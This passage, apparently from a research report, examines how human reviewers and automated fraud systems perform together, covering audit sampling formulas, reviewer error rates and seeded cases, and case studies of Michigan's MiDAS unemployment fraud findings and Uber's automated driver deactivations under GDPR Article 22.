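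People working with software did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than either the people or the software alone, whichever was better, by 0.23. This loss was larger, at 0.53, when the answer was a choice between two options, as it is for an analyst who must approve or decline. Showing people an explanation or the software's confidence level made no significant difference.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the software performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the software was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. In one experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the software 73% and the two together 69%. When the same experiment asked people to identify birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with software that scored 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people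 who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the software.

Detecting fake reviews is the task in the article closest to detecting payment fraud. The 2021 analyst experiment could not have qualified for inclusion, because it doesn't report how accurate the model would have been without the analysts. Without that figure, nobody can tell which half of the finding applies to those three analysts. If the model alone would have made better decisions than they did in the review band, the retailer might have done better without them.

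The meta-analysis also provides little evidence about dividing work between a fraud model and its reviewers. In more than 95% of the combinations it covers, a person made the final decision on each case after getting the software's advice. The retailer's model, by contrast, decided most orders alone and passed only the doubtful ones to reviewers. Only three of the 106 experiments gave people and software separate parts of the job. In one of these, software classified an image when its confidence was higher than the confidence it predicted for a person, and sent the rest to people. People and software together were 84% accurate, against 67% for people alone and 75% for the software alone. This method resembles learning to defer, but with real people in place of simulated analysts.

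### Language-model assistants

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the meta-analysis for generative AI, which can write out its reasons in ordinary sentences, and found a similar pattern in 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, since few researchers had tested the AI alone. Unlike in the 2024 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, though the researchers treat this as a lead to follow up, not as proof of cause. AI agents did the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each step.

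Anti-money-laundering teams are an obvious place to use such assistants. According to *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), banks' monitoring rules tend to produce large numbers of alerts that analysts must review and document, though these rarely lead to a report to the authorities. In *Co-Investigator AI* (2025), Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues describe language-model agents that draft these reports for investigators to correct. They claim the system produces reports faster and more accurately than traditional methods, but a better-written report is not evidence that the investigator was right to suspect the customer.

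*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a month of live use in which three full-time analysts looked for money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. A model picked out suspicious accounts, and a language model wrote a short explanation of why each one looked risky. A larger share of these alerts proved worthwhile than under the bank's old rules, and the analysts said the explanations drew their attention to warning signs they did not usually monitor. The model chose the alerts, so the larger share does not show whether the explanations improved the analysts' judgement. To test that, the bank would have to give them similar alerts with and without explanations, as the two order-review experiments did.

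Similar experiments on other tasks have had mixed results. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people received a recommendation from a predictive model, and some also saw a language model's analysis of the case. The analysis did not significantly improve their accuracy, whether it came with the recommendation or after it.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions from the American law school entrance test with help from an AI that scored 60% on its own. Those who saw only the AI's answer were right 48.5% of the time, while those who also saw a language model's explanation were right 72.5% of the time. With the explanation, people rejected fewer of the AI's correct answers (10.8% instead of 37.5%) and answered correctly more often when the AI was wrong (47.5% instead of 27.5%).

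A test question contains everything needed to check the reasoning, which may be why explanations worked so well there. An analyst told that a delivery address is new can confirm this, but still doesn't know whether the customer has moved house or a thief has the card. Even the law-test participants failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes, although it was wrong on 40% of the questions.

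## How many decisions to sample, and how to check the reviewers

Both analyst experiments used orders from the review band, so they give no information about the orders that the model approved or blocked on its own. Those orders make up most of a shop's decisions, and a company can learn about them only by checking some that nothing has flagged.

### Checking orders that nobody flagged

Suppose a system approves 95,000 orders without review and sends 5,000 to analysts, who find 1,000 frauds. The company knows that a fifth of the reviewed orders are fraudulent, but it can't tell from them whether the other 95,000 contain 100 frauds or 2,000. A random audit sample of 1,000 unreviewed orders would contain about one fraud in the first case and 21 in the second.

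Random checks are useful for measuring how often the system is wrong, but they are a poor way to catch fraud. *Tradeoffs in Streaming Binary Classification under Limited Inspection Resources* (2021) proves that the share of fraud they catch is proportional to the share of transactions inspected, so checking 2% of orders stops about 2% of the fraud.

Testing a new model against old decisions is no substitute for reviewing a sample of decisions. In the courier case from *Argo-Bench*, GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, had to find the thieves among 308 couriers whom the risk engine had warned but not deactivated. It trained a statistical model on data from an earlier period, counting couriers as thieves if the engine had deactivated them or staff had confirmed a theft. The statistical model scored 0.932 on later data, where 1 would mean that it ranked every labelled thief above every other courier.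 The theft labels were reliable, but a courier whom the engine had left active was not necessarily honest, so a high score could partly mean that the model was copying the engine's mistakes. The instructions had recommended using this history as a guide, and the agent described the labels as proxies in its note.

### Releasing a few blocked orders

Releasing a random few of the blocked orders is the best way to measure false declines. Senthil Nathan, in *Train, Evaluate, Repeat*, another talk about Stripe, notes that such experiments also supply training data for the next model. Fairness is another reason to release some orders. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* describes an experiment in which each new model learned from labels that included earlier models' false positives, and concludes that companies must deal with this problem if their systems are to treat different groups fairly.

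The price of the experiment depends on how precise the answer has to be. If a share p of n released orders turns out to be legitimate, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

In Manapat's example, the company released 5,000 payments and 1,000 were good, so the estimated false-decline rate is 20%, accurate to within about 1.1 percentage points. At the earlier costs of $150 for a missed fraud and $60 for a false decline, the company loses $600,000 to fraud and avoids $60,000 in false-decline costs, for a net cost of $540,000. Releasing only 400 payments would cost about $43,000 and give a margin of error of 3.9 points, which is enough to tell a 20% false-decline rate from a 10% one.

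Releasing orders just above the threshold costs less than releasing those with a higher chance of fraud. Each release costs $55.50 on average at a 55% chance of fraud and $139.50 at 95%. A company can also limit the cost by capping the value of the orders it releases, but then it learns nothing about orders above the cap.

Some limits remain however much the company spends. The company gets the results only after the dispute period. Fraud that no cardholder notices counts as a good order, which makes the false-decline rate look too high. Criminals who get one payment through may try the same card again, so a release should cover only that payment and not whitelist the card. A bank also can't release a payment that the law requires it to stop.

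The release should include orders that reviewers declined as well as those that software blocked, since reviewers may account for most rejections. Asking a colleague to recheck a declined order is cheaper than releasing it, but provides only another opinion on whether the order was fraudulent.

### How many cases to check

If a share e of decisions is wrong, the chance that a random sample of n decisions contains at least one error is

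1 − (1 − e)^n.

The table gives the smallest sample for which this chance reaches 95%. For now it assumes that the reviewer recognises every error.

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Cases to check |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A company can use the same formula to interpret a clean sample. After n checks without an error, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n, so after 300 clean checks the rate is probably below 1%. If the sample contains one error, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and with two it is about 6.3/n.

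*Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes a detection method that flagged 466 accounts. Only 81 were known frauds, so the method's precision appeared to be 17%. But a check of 20 of the other 385 accounts found signs of fraud in all 20. If those 20 were chosen at random, the 3/n rule implies that at least 85% of the 385 were probably fraudulent, which matches the published interval of 85% to 100%. The method's overall precision would then be at least 87%. The check relied on the platform's deactivations and case notes, so any mistakes in those records would carry over into the estimate.

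Finding an error takes fewer cases than measuring how common errors are. To estimate an error rate of about 1% to within half a percentage point, a company needs roughly 1,500 cases. That number hardly depends on how many decisions the company makes, unless the sample is a large share of them. If both check 2% of decisions, a shop with 1,000 orders a day reviews only 20 cases a day, while a marketplace with a million orders a day reviews 20,000.

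Old checks also lose value because the error rate may have risen since the audited decisions, so Deng adds an allowance for that rise. Suppose the company will tolerate 2% fraud among approved orders and allows for a rise of one percentage point. The clean sample must then rule out a rate of 1%, which takes 299 cases instead of 149. If the allowance is as large as the limit, no sample is big enough. In Deng's simulations with an unsafe system, using half the correct allowance led to wrongly approving automation in up to 61% of trials, compared with 4% when the allowance was correct.

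Deng also simulated the effect of audits on workload, using past online payments and a three-day wait for outcomes.

| Share of payments audited | Share of payments people reviewed in total |
|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 37.6% |

With few audits, the company lacked the evidence to automate more decisions and analysts had to make the rest, while too many audits took up the analysts' time. The best rate varied with the data set and the length of the wait, so 10% is not a general recommendation. The simulated reviewers also made no mistakes, because each audit revealed the data set's own label.

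Payment companies, banks and marketplaces do not appear to publish the share of automated decisions they draw at random for checking. Stripe says only that it samples a small subset of payments, and the 5% in Manapat's talk comes from an invented example. A company choosing a sampling rate therefore has to start from its own losses and error rates.

### Checking large orders more often

Random selection does not require equal chances. Suppose a shop approves 95,000 small orders averaging $60 and 5,000 large ones averaging $800, and checks 300 of each. It finds 3 frauds among the small orders and 12 among the large. Pooling the results gives an error rate of 2.5%, which is wrong because the shop checked large orders far more heavily. Each group has to count according to its real size:

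0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 4% = 1.15%.

The estimates imply 950 fraudulent small orders worth $57,000 and 200 fraudulent large ones worth $160,000, so large orders make up a twentieth of all orders but nearly three quarters of the money lost to fraud. In Deng's data sets, fraud's share of the money also differed widely from its share of the transactions. It was about three times as large among automatically approved card transactions, but less than a twentieth as large among Bitcoin transactions.

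The estimate of total losses is most precise when the number of orders checked in each group is proportional to the group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of the loss per order. For 600 checks in this example, that means about 350 large orders and 250 small ones, assuming all orders in a group have the same value.

Every order still needs some chance of selection, because a group with no chance drops out of the estimate. But a very small chance makes the estimate swing wildly from month to month. If the shop checks one in 5,000 cheap orders, for example, each error it finds counts as 5,000 errors.

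### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

The analysts in the two experiments often judged orders wrongly, and an auditor will sometimes do the same. If the true error rate is e, the reviewer catch rate is c and the reviewer false-alarm rate is a, the share of decisions that reviewers report as errors is

r = ec + (1 − e)a.

With a true error rate of 1%, a catch rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, reviewers report 0.70% + 4.95% = 5.65%. The system looks more than five times as bad as it is, and only about one reported error in eight is real. Solving for e recovers the true rate:

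e = (r − a)/(c − a) = (5.65% − 5%)/(70% − 5%) = 1%.

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

When errors are rare, the estimated error rate depends heavily on the assumed false-alarm rate. If the false-alarm rate were really 4.5%, the same reports would imply an error rate of about 1.8%, and if it were 5.5%, about 0.2%. The estimate can also be negative, which means either that the sample was unlucky or that the company has overestimated its reviewers' false-alarm rate.

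The correction also magnifies chance variation. To estimate the 1% rate to within half a point, the company would need about 19,400 cases instead of 1,500, even if it knew c and a exactly. Sending every reported error to a senior colleague usually takes less work, because it removes most of the false alarms, but it can't catch the 30% of errors that the first reviewer passed as correct.

### How soon a sample finds a fault

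Suppose a software update introduces a fault that affects 2% of decisions, and the company checks 50 random decisions a day. The chance of drawing at least one faulty decision is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%, on the first day. It rises to 87% after two days and 95% after three. If reviewers catch only 70% of the faulty decisions they check, the chance that they notice the fault on the first day drops to about 51%. For a fault that affects 0.1% of decisions, even a perfect reviewer would need about 60 days to reach a 95% chance of finding it.

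A company can judge whether its checks catch faults fast enough by working out how much it loses before one is caught. If it checks one decision in 400, it will make an average of 400 faulty decisions up to and including the first one it checks, however rare the fault is. At a loss of $150 each, that comes to $60,000, or about $86,000 if reviewers catch 70% of the errors they check. A company that can't afford this must check a larger share of decisions or check all of them automatically. The percentage checked matters for limiting these losses, although it hardly matters for estimating an error rate.

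Random checks are too slow for faults that do most of their damage within hours, as a wrong price can. They are also slow to reveal a rise in an existing error rate. If 1% of decisions are normally wrong, 50 daily checks will find an error on about two days in five, so a single error is little evidence of a rise. A week of 350 checks would find an average of 3.5 errors at the usual rate and 10.5 if the rate had tripled. An alarm set at eight errors a week would go off falsely in about 3% of weeks at the usual rate, and would catch the tripling in about four weeks out of five.

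### Rare errors are easier to miss

Errors are harder for auditors to catch when a system is good, because they see hundreds of correct decisions for every few wrong ones. Psychologists have studied this problem in visual search, where people look for a target in a picture. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), observers missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to a later summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers have since repeated the finding with letters, road hazards, mammograms and pictures of skin lesions.

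Training does not prevent the effect. In a 2013 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, newly trained American airport screeners examined five sets of X-rayed bags. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, banned objects were scarce in every set except the fourth. The screeners found a larger share of them in that set, and the improvement lasted into the fifth.

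For targets rarer than 1%, the main evidence comes from *Airport Scanner*, a phone game in which players inspect luggage. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from the game. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players' unfamiliarity with the rarest items may explain part of the gap.

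*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer "absent", a shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other things did not change reliably. Professionals and novices did not differ significantly. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported the largest effects and more than half of the eligible results lacked the data needed for inclusion.

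None of this work involved fraud or prices, and reading an order record is different from searching a picture. The shift was also larger when people learned after every picture whether they had been right, and fraud reviewers seldom learn this. Caruso and colleagues also describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories without feedback and made the opposite mistake, including more doubtful items in a category as it became rarer. When people compared photographs of unfamiliar faces, a task close to checking identity documents, they missed more of the rare mismatches only if they had feedback. An auditor of fraud decisions could therefore drift towards missing errors or towards flagging correct decisions as errors.

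This affects the correction for reviewers' mistakes. Suppose a company tests its auditors on cases, half of which are errors, and measures a catch rate of 93%, but the rate falls to 70% in daily work, as the 2005 figures would suggest. From the reported 5.65%, the company would calculate an error rate of 0.74% instead of the true 1%. A difference in the false-alarm rate between the test and daily work could distort the result more, because the calculation is so sensitive to that rate.

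### Seeded cases

Airports deal with both problems by projecting images of guns and explosives into the X-rays of real bags. When a screener reports one, the machine immediately shows that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must retrain. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes this system and reports laboratory tests of whether such seeded cases also help people find real targets.

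In their last experiment, 81 people looked for a T or an O among similar letters. Each target appeared in 10% of the ordinary pictures. Adding 50 seeded pictures to 150 ordinary ones raised the share of targets found in the ordinary pictures from 68.7% to 74.4%, with almost no false alarms. Most of the gain was for the letter that made up 80% of the seeds. People found 78.9% of those targets, up from 70.5%. In an earlier experiment, seeding did not help people find a letter that never appeared in the seeds. An auditor whose seeded cases all involve stolen cards may therefore get no better at spotting false identities.

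Seeding took a lot of reviewing effort in these tests, since a quarter of the pictures were seeds. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) examined whether that effort would be better spent on a second reader. In one arrangement, two people examined every image, and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person examined each image and spent the time saved on seeded images, which raised the share of images containing targets from 4% to 44%. With seeding, people found more targets but also raised more false alarms. The researchers found no convincing improvement in people's ability to tell images with targets from those without, though only 14 first-stage observers took part in each experiment.

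The case for seeding is stronger as a way of measuring reviewers. A company needs roughly 320 seeded errors to estimate a catch rate of about 70% to within five points. With 50, the margin of error is 13 points, too wide to rank individual analysts. To measure a false-alarm rate of 5% to within one point, the company also needs about 1,800 seeded correct decisions. Fraud teams can draw both kinds of case from old orders whose outcomes are clear, and a pricing team can plant a product whose record gives a cost of $4 instead of $40. The reviewer's verdict on a seeded case must not affect a real customer or a live price.

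Seeding errors at the natural rate would take far too long. With 50 checks a day and one seeded error in every 100, a company would wait nearly two years for 320 of them. Seeding more often changes how often reviewers expect errors, which may change the share they catch. That matters less if the seeding is permanent, because reviewers then judge real errors under the same conditions.

### Blind second review

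In a blind second review, another person judges the case without seeing the first verdict. The system's score should also stay hidden if the aim is an independent opinion. The table shows how two reviewers would perform with the catch and false-alarm rates used above, assuming their mistakes were unrelated and 1% of decisions were wrong.

| What counts as an error | Errors caught | Correct decisions reported | Reported errors that are real |
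|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer reports it | 70% | 5% | 12% |
| Either of two reports it | 91% | 9.8% | 9% |
| Both report it | 49% | 0.3% | 66% |
| A third reviewer settles disagreements | 78% | 0.7% | 52% |

Real reviewers probably do less well, because they tend to miss the same cases. Chen and Howe cite earlier work by Wolfe's group in which two observers missed as many targets as the better of the two did alone. Becker and colleagues describe the evidence on second readers as mixed. One possible explanation, from *Errors in visual search*, is that people miss clearly visible targets almost at random but tend to miss the same hard-to-see ones every time. A second analyst may therefore catch a fraud that a colleague missed through inattention, but still miss a well-disguised one that the colleague also missed.

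Blind review also gives a rough catch rate without seeded cases. If the second reviewer finds 70 errors that a senior colleague confirms, and the first reviewer had found 49 of them, the first reviewer's catch rate is about 70%. This figure is too high if both reviewers miss the same hard errors.

Companies that measure agreement between reviewers should not rely on the percentage of matching verdicts. The two reviewers in the table would agree on 90% of cases, mainly because nearly every decision is correct and both usually say so. Cohen's kappa adjusts for agreement expected by chance:

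κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

Two people who each report 5.65% of cases at random would agree 89.3% of the time, so kappa here is 0.08. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. On a sample in which half the decisions were wrong, the same two reviewers would agree on 74% of cases, yet their kappa would be 0.45. A company can therefore compare these figures over time only if the share of errors in its samples stays about the same.

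## Michigan's fraud findings with and without staff involvement

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency is a public agency, not a business, but it offers a rare comparison between fraud findings made by software alone and those made with staff involved. Between 2013 and 2015 it accused tens of thousands of claimants of fraud, and it later reviewed findings of both kinds. This section compares the two by reversal rate, the share of fraud findings that the agency withdrew after review.

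### How MiDAS found fraud

The agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. Charette writes in *Michigan’s MiDAS Unemployment System* that one aim was to cut more than 400 jobs, about a third of the agency's staff. The number of people suspected of fraud soon grew fivefold. Until August 2015, MiDAS could issue a fraud finding without anyone looking at the case.

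Much of what is known about the process comes from a lawsuit against agency officials. Midpage's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019) summarises a federal appeal court's ruling, which took the claimants' account as true because the case had not reached trial. MiDAS compared claims with other records. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire that did not explain why fraud was suspected. If the claimant did not reply or chose any affirmative answer, the system automatically found fraud. Claimants had ten days to respond, according to Route Fifty's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026).

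Wage averaging produced many of the false discrepancies. Suppose a woman earns $650 a week for the first eight weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses her job and claims benefits for the last five. Her employer reports $5,200 for the quarter. Averaged over all 13 weeks, that is $400 a week, so she appears to have hidden $400 of earnings in each week of her claim.

The penalty was four times the disputed benefits, on top of repayment. *Automated Stategraft*, a law-review case study by Kohl, gives the example of a claimant who had received $10,000 and would owe $50,000 plus interest. The agency could take the money from wages and tax refunds. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, but MiDAS reopened claims from as far back as 2007 and sent notices to old addresses, so many people missed the deadline without knowing about it.

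### Two reviews and several totals

The agency first re-examined 22,427 findings that MiDAS had made alone and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). It then reviewed roughly 28,000 findings with some staff involvement. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives an interim count for about half of these. The final count appeared that August in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

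| Published | Findings covered | Number reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | Made by computer alone, first review | 22,427 | 20,965 (93%) |
| May 2017 | Some staff involvement, interim | 14,454 | 6,872 (47.5%) |
| August 2017 | Made by computer alone, final | 40,195 | 85% |
| August 2017 | Started by computer, then referred to an investigator, final | 22,589 | 44% |

Across both final groups, the agency reversed 43,928 of 62,784 findings (70%), according to SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). These totals exclude 4,955 findings that claimants had already appealed.

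In December 2016 the agency counted 53,633 cases in total, and for much of the next year it spoke of about 50,000. By August the total had passed 62,000, while the group with staff involvement had shrunk by more than 5,000. The agency must have added cases and may also have moved some from one group to the other, but it didn't explain the change in its announcement.

This makes the fall from 93% to 85% hard to interpret. If the final computer-only group includes every finding from the first review, the agency reversed about 74% of the remaining 17,800. The evidence of fraud in those cases may have been stronger, or the agency may have applied a different standard.

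Later accounts often apply a percentage to the wrong total. Kohl applies the 93% to more than 60,000 findings, and Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017) applies the 85% to all 62,784, so both overstate the number of reversals. Kohl's figure of 40,000 wrongly accused people matches the agency's early estimate of how many people's cases it was reviewing, including people whose findings it later upheld.

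A separate figure of 92% comes from a state audit. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that claimants appealed. The other 92% included findings that judges modified or sent back to the agency, so it is not an error rate either. Claimants who appealed may also have had better evidence than those who did not.

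### Did staff halve the errors?

The final error rate was 85% without staff involvement and 44% with it, or about half as high. Charette calls the lower figure an "improvement", though still a very poor result. Staff involvement may not explain all of the difference, because the agency did not assign cases to staff at random and the two groups may have differed before anyone looked at them.

If 56% of the claimants whose cases went to staff had committed fraud, staff could have approved every accusation without reading it and the reversal rate would still have been 44%. This could have happened if, for example, MiDAS decided the cases of people who had moved and never saw the questionnaire, while staff received the cases of people who had replied.

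Staff may also have removed far more than half of the false accusations. If they had received 1,000 accusations just like the automated ones, 850 would have been false. To bring the share of false findings down to 44% while keeping all 150 true ones, staff would have had to dismiss about 730 of the 850, or 86%. The published figures are consistent with either explanation because they count only the accusations that became findings. The agency would have to disclose how many accusations staff dismissed, and how cases reached them, for anyone to tell which is right.

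It is also unclear what the staff did. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) describes "involvement by agency staff and contact with the claimant". By May the agency referred to "some level of staff involvement", and in August to cases passed to an investigator "for further review or action". Those descriptions could cover a full investigation or a single phone call. The difference matters in law because a token approval doesn't count as meaningful human involvement.

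A reversal did not prove that the claimant was innocent. In the wage-averaging cases, the agency withdrew the finding unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown of wages, which the agency often had trouble getting. Some of those claimants may have concealed earnings, but nobody could now prove it. The agency also said that in most of the final reversals, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not meant to commit fraud.

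The upheld findings don't prove guilt either. The agency was reviewing its own decisions, and 15% of the interim reversals happened because it reached the claimant and got new information. Some of the people it couldn't reach might also have had a good explanation.

### When reviewers and software use the same data

The interim count gives reasons for the reversals of findings with staff involvement:

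| Reason for reversal | Share of reversals |
|---|---|
| The agency had averaged wages over a quarter | 72% |
| The claimant supplied new information | 15% |
| Information arrived after the decision | 7.5% |
| There had been no overpayment | 5% |
| The appeals office returned the case | 0.5% |

Wage averaging, a single faulty calculation, therefore accounts for about 4,950 of the 6,872 reversals, which is most of the known errors that got past staff. The agency reversed about 1,900 of the other 9,500 findings, or 20%.

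Staff probably relied on the same averages as the software. Averaging was the agency's own practice until the US Department of Labor disallowed it, so staff could have done this without being careless or deferential. An employee who saw $400 a week in the wage record and no wages on the claim would have reached the same conclusion as MiDAS. That would not be automation bias, because the employee had no evidence against the system's answer. The published counts can't show how often automation bias also played a part.

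Errors of this kind make any second opinion less effective. Suppose that 1,000 accusations are false, and that half of them come from data that the software and the reviewers share. A reviewer who catches none of those errors and 70% of the others catches 350. A second reviewer with the same catch rate raises the total to 455. If none of the errors came from shared data, the two reviewers would catch 910, or 91%, as in the earlier example of blind second review.

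Review increases the share of remaining errors that come from the shared data. In this example, 650 false accusations are left after the first review, and 500 of them (77%) come from the shared data. So wage averaging, which caused 72% of the interim reversals, may have caused a much smaller share of MiDAS's original errors. A similar list of reasons for the automated findings would help settle this, but the agency did not publish one.

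Missing documents were another problem. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a Detroit Free Press investigation, found signs that the agency had lost or corrupted records when it moved them from its old computer. A consultant reported in May 2014 that staff working on transferred cases often no longer had the source documents. At one hearing, a claims examiner could see that the agency had issued a second decision on the fraud question but couldn't find it.

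Staff could sometimes have found what the software missed. One claimant faxed his form to the agency, which stored it in a separate document system that MiDAS could not read. An employee who opened that system would have seen the form. But a quarterly wage total does not show which weeks a claimant worked, so staff would have needed a payslip or a call to the claimant or employer. Similarly, pricing staff cannot detect a mistyped cost by checking the price against that same cost.

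Judges caught some of these errors because claimants brought their own records to the hearings. In April 2014, a judge threw out a MiDAS fraud finding against a landscaping worker who had told the agency that he had quit his job. The agency clearly had this information, because it had denied him benefits for quitting. The judge blamed a "glitch" in the new system. His ruling did not change the software, which issued findings for another 15 months.

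A small audit would have exposed a problem this large if the auditors had used evidence from outside the file. If 93% of findings were wrong, a random sample of ten would contain about nine wrong ones. But auditors who relied on the same averages and incomplete records might have passed most of the ten.

### Staff-only findings after August 2015

The agency stopped issuing automatic fraud findings in August 2015. Since then, trained staff have made fraud findings, contacting the claimant or employer if they need more information. MiDAS remained in use, and employees verified the fraud cases.

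The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) describes changes later confirmed in a federal lawsuit. The agency promised to keep collecting wage records that tied earnings to particular weeks, to send findings by post as well as email, and to delay collecting money while an appeal was pending. Requiring weekly wages addresses the cause of most of the interim reversals, which adding reviewers would not have done. Kohl reports that Michigan also cut the maximum penalty from 400% to 100%.

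The agency said in August 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million. A separate class action ended in January 2024, when a state court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. That payment compensated people for harm caused by the accusations, such as lost homes, and is not evidence of how accurate the new procedure was.

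No published audit appears to have sampled fraud findings made by staff alone and checked how many were wrong. The closest figure is that judges reversed or modified 41% of the agency's decisions on appeal in the year to September 2016. But that figure covers appeals of every kind, some possibly against decisions made before the change, and claimants often brought facts the agency had not seen.

Later audits found problems with how the agency processed claims and set penalties. During the pandemic, the agency reassigned its investigators to speed up payments. WXYZ reported that, according to a state audit, the agency had also not properly documented its procedures for processing claims, which led to inconsistent decisions. Another audit found missing or incorrect penalties in 21 of 25 misrepresentation cases (84%), according to Michigan Capitol Confidential. The auditors blamed faulty programming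 in MiDAS, so the agency was still relying on the software for penalties after returning fraud decisions to people. The 84% figure covers only penalty errors, and the claimants may all have committed fraud.

Michigan's health department now uses an AI tool to check applications for food assistance. A department official told state senators in March 2026 that staff could review only relatively few cases by hand, whereas the tool could scan all of them before any money went out. The department told Michigan Advance that staff still make every decision. The federal error rate it is trying to reduce doesn't count eligible people the department wrongly turns away, so a fall in that rate would not show whether staff were catching false refusals.

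## Uber's driver suspensions and the legal test for human involvement

Michigan's unemployment agency never explained exactly what its staff did when they took part in a fraud finding. In the European Union, what staff did can determine whether a decision was lawful. Uber drivers have argued about this in Dutch courts, and in August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million for deactivating drivers automatically. This section covers whether such decisions were lawful. Neither the rulings nor the regulator's published findings show how many of the accused drivers had committed fraud.

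### What Article 22 prohibits

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing of their data, if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Regulators read this as a ban on such decisions, so a company can break it even if nobody has objected.

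A company may still automate such a decision if automation is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that these exceptions come with safeguards. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The GDPR's preamble mentions fraud prevention as a purpose for which a law might authorise automation, but a company's own anti-fraud policy does not provide that authorisation.

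Many pricing and fraud decisions fall outside Article 22. A discount that applies to every customer, for example, is not a decision about an individual. Under guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a personalised price could have a significant effect if, for instance, it is so high that it shuts someone out of a service. Refusing an order for a television probably affects the customer too little to qualify, but refusing credit or closing a bank account can affect them a great deal. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) mentions a case between these extremes, in which a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes.

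Under the 2018 guidelines, a company can't avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions just by having an employee click "confirm" on each one. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

Having a person make the final decision may not meet the legal test for human involvement if an earlier score has in effect settled the outcome. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a score from Schufa, a German credit agency, is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to a fraud vendor's risk score that determines whether a bank opens an account.

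### Two employees who had to agree

Four drivers went to court in Amsterdam after Uber deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud. WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the first ruling, reports that software looked for signs of fraud and that Uber deactivated a driver only if two employees in its risk team agreed. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the later appeal, the software applied dozens of rules, and Uber's protocols required the employees to examine other facts before they confirmed or ruled out fraud.

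On 11 March 2021 the district court accepted that this was enough human involvement. Computer Weekly's *Uber ordered to reinstate six drivers fired by automated process* reports that the court ordered Uber to give two of the drivers the data it had used against them. The court also considered that an automatic temporary block had no lasting effect and so fell outside Article 22. The Dutch regulator later took a different view of temporary blocks.

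The appeal court disagreed on 4 April 2023. It rejected Uber's "human in the loop" defence and regarded the reviews as only symbolic, according to *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, an entry in the database of Eurofound, an EU agency. WageIndicator's *April 2023* explains that human involvement has to be meaningful, and Uber had not shown that its employees' part was much more than symbolic. The court therefore did not have to find that the two employees had ignored the cases.

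Uber described what its reviewers were supposed to do but did not show what they had done in these cases. According to WageIndicator, no one had contacted the drivers personally, and the drivers told the court that they had no chance to give their views or contest the decision. A reviewer who relies on trip records alone may be unable to tell a deliberate detour from one forced by a closed road.

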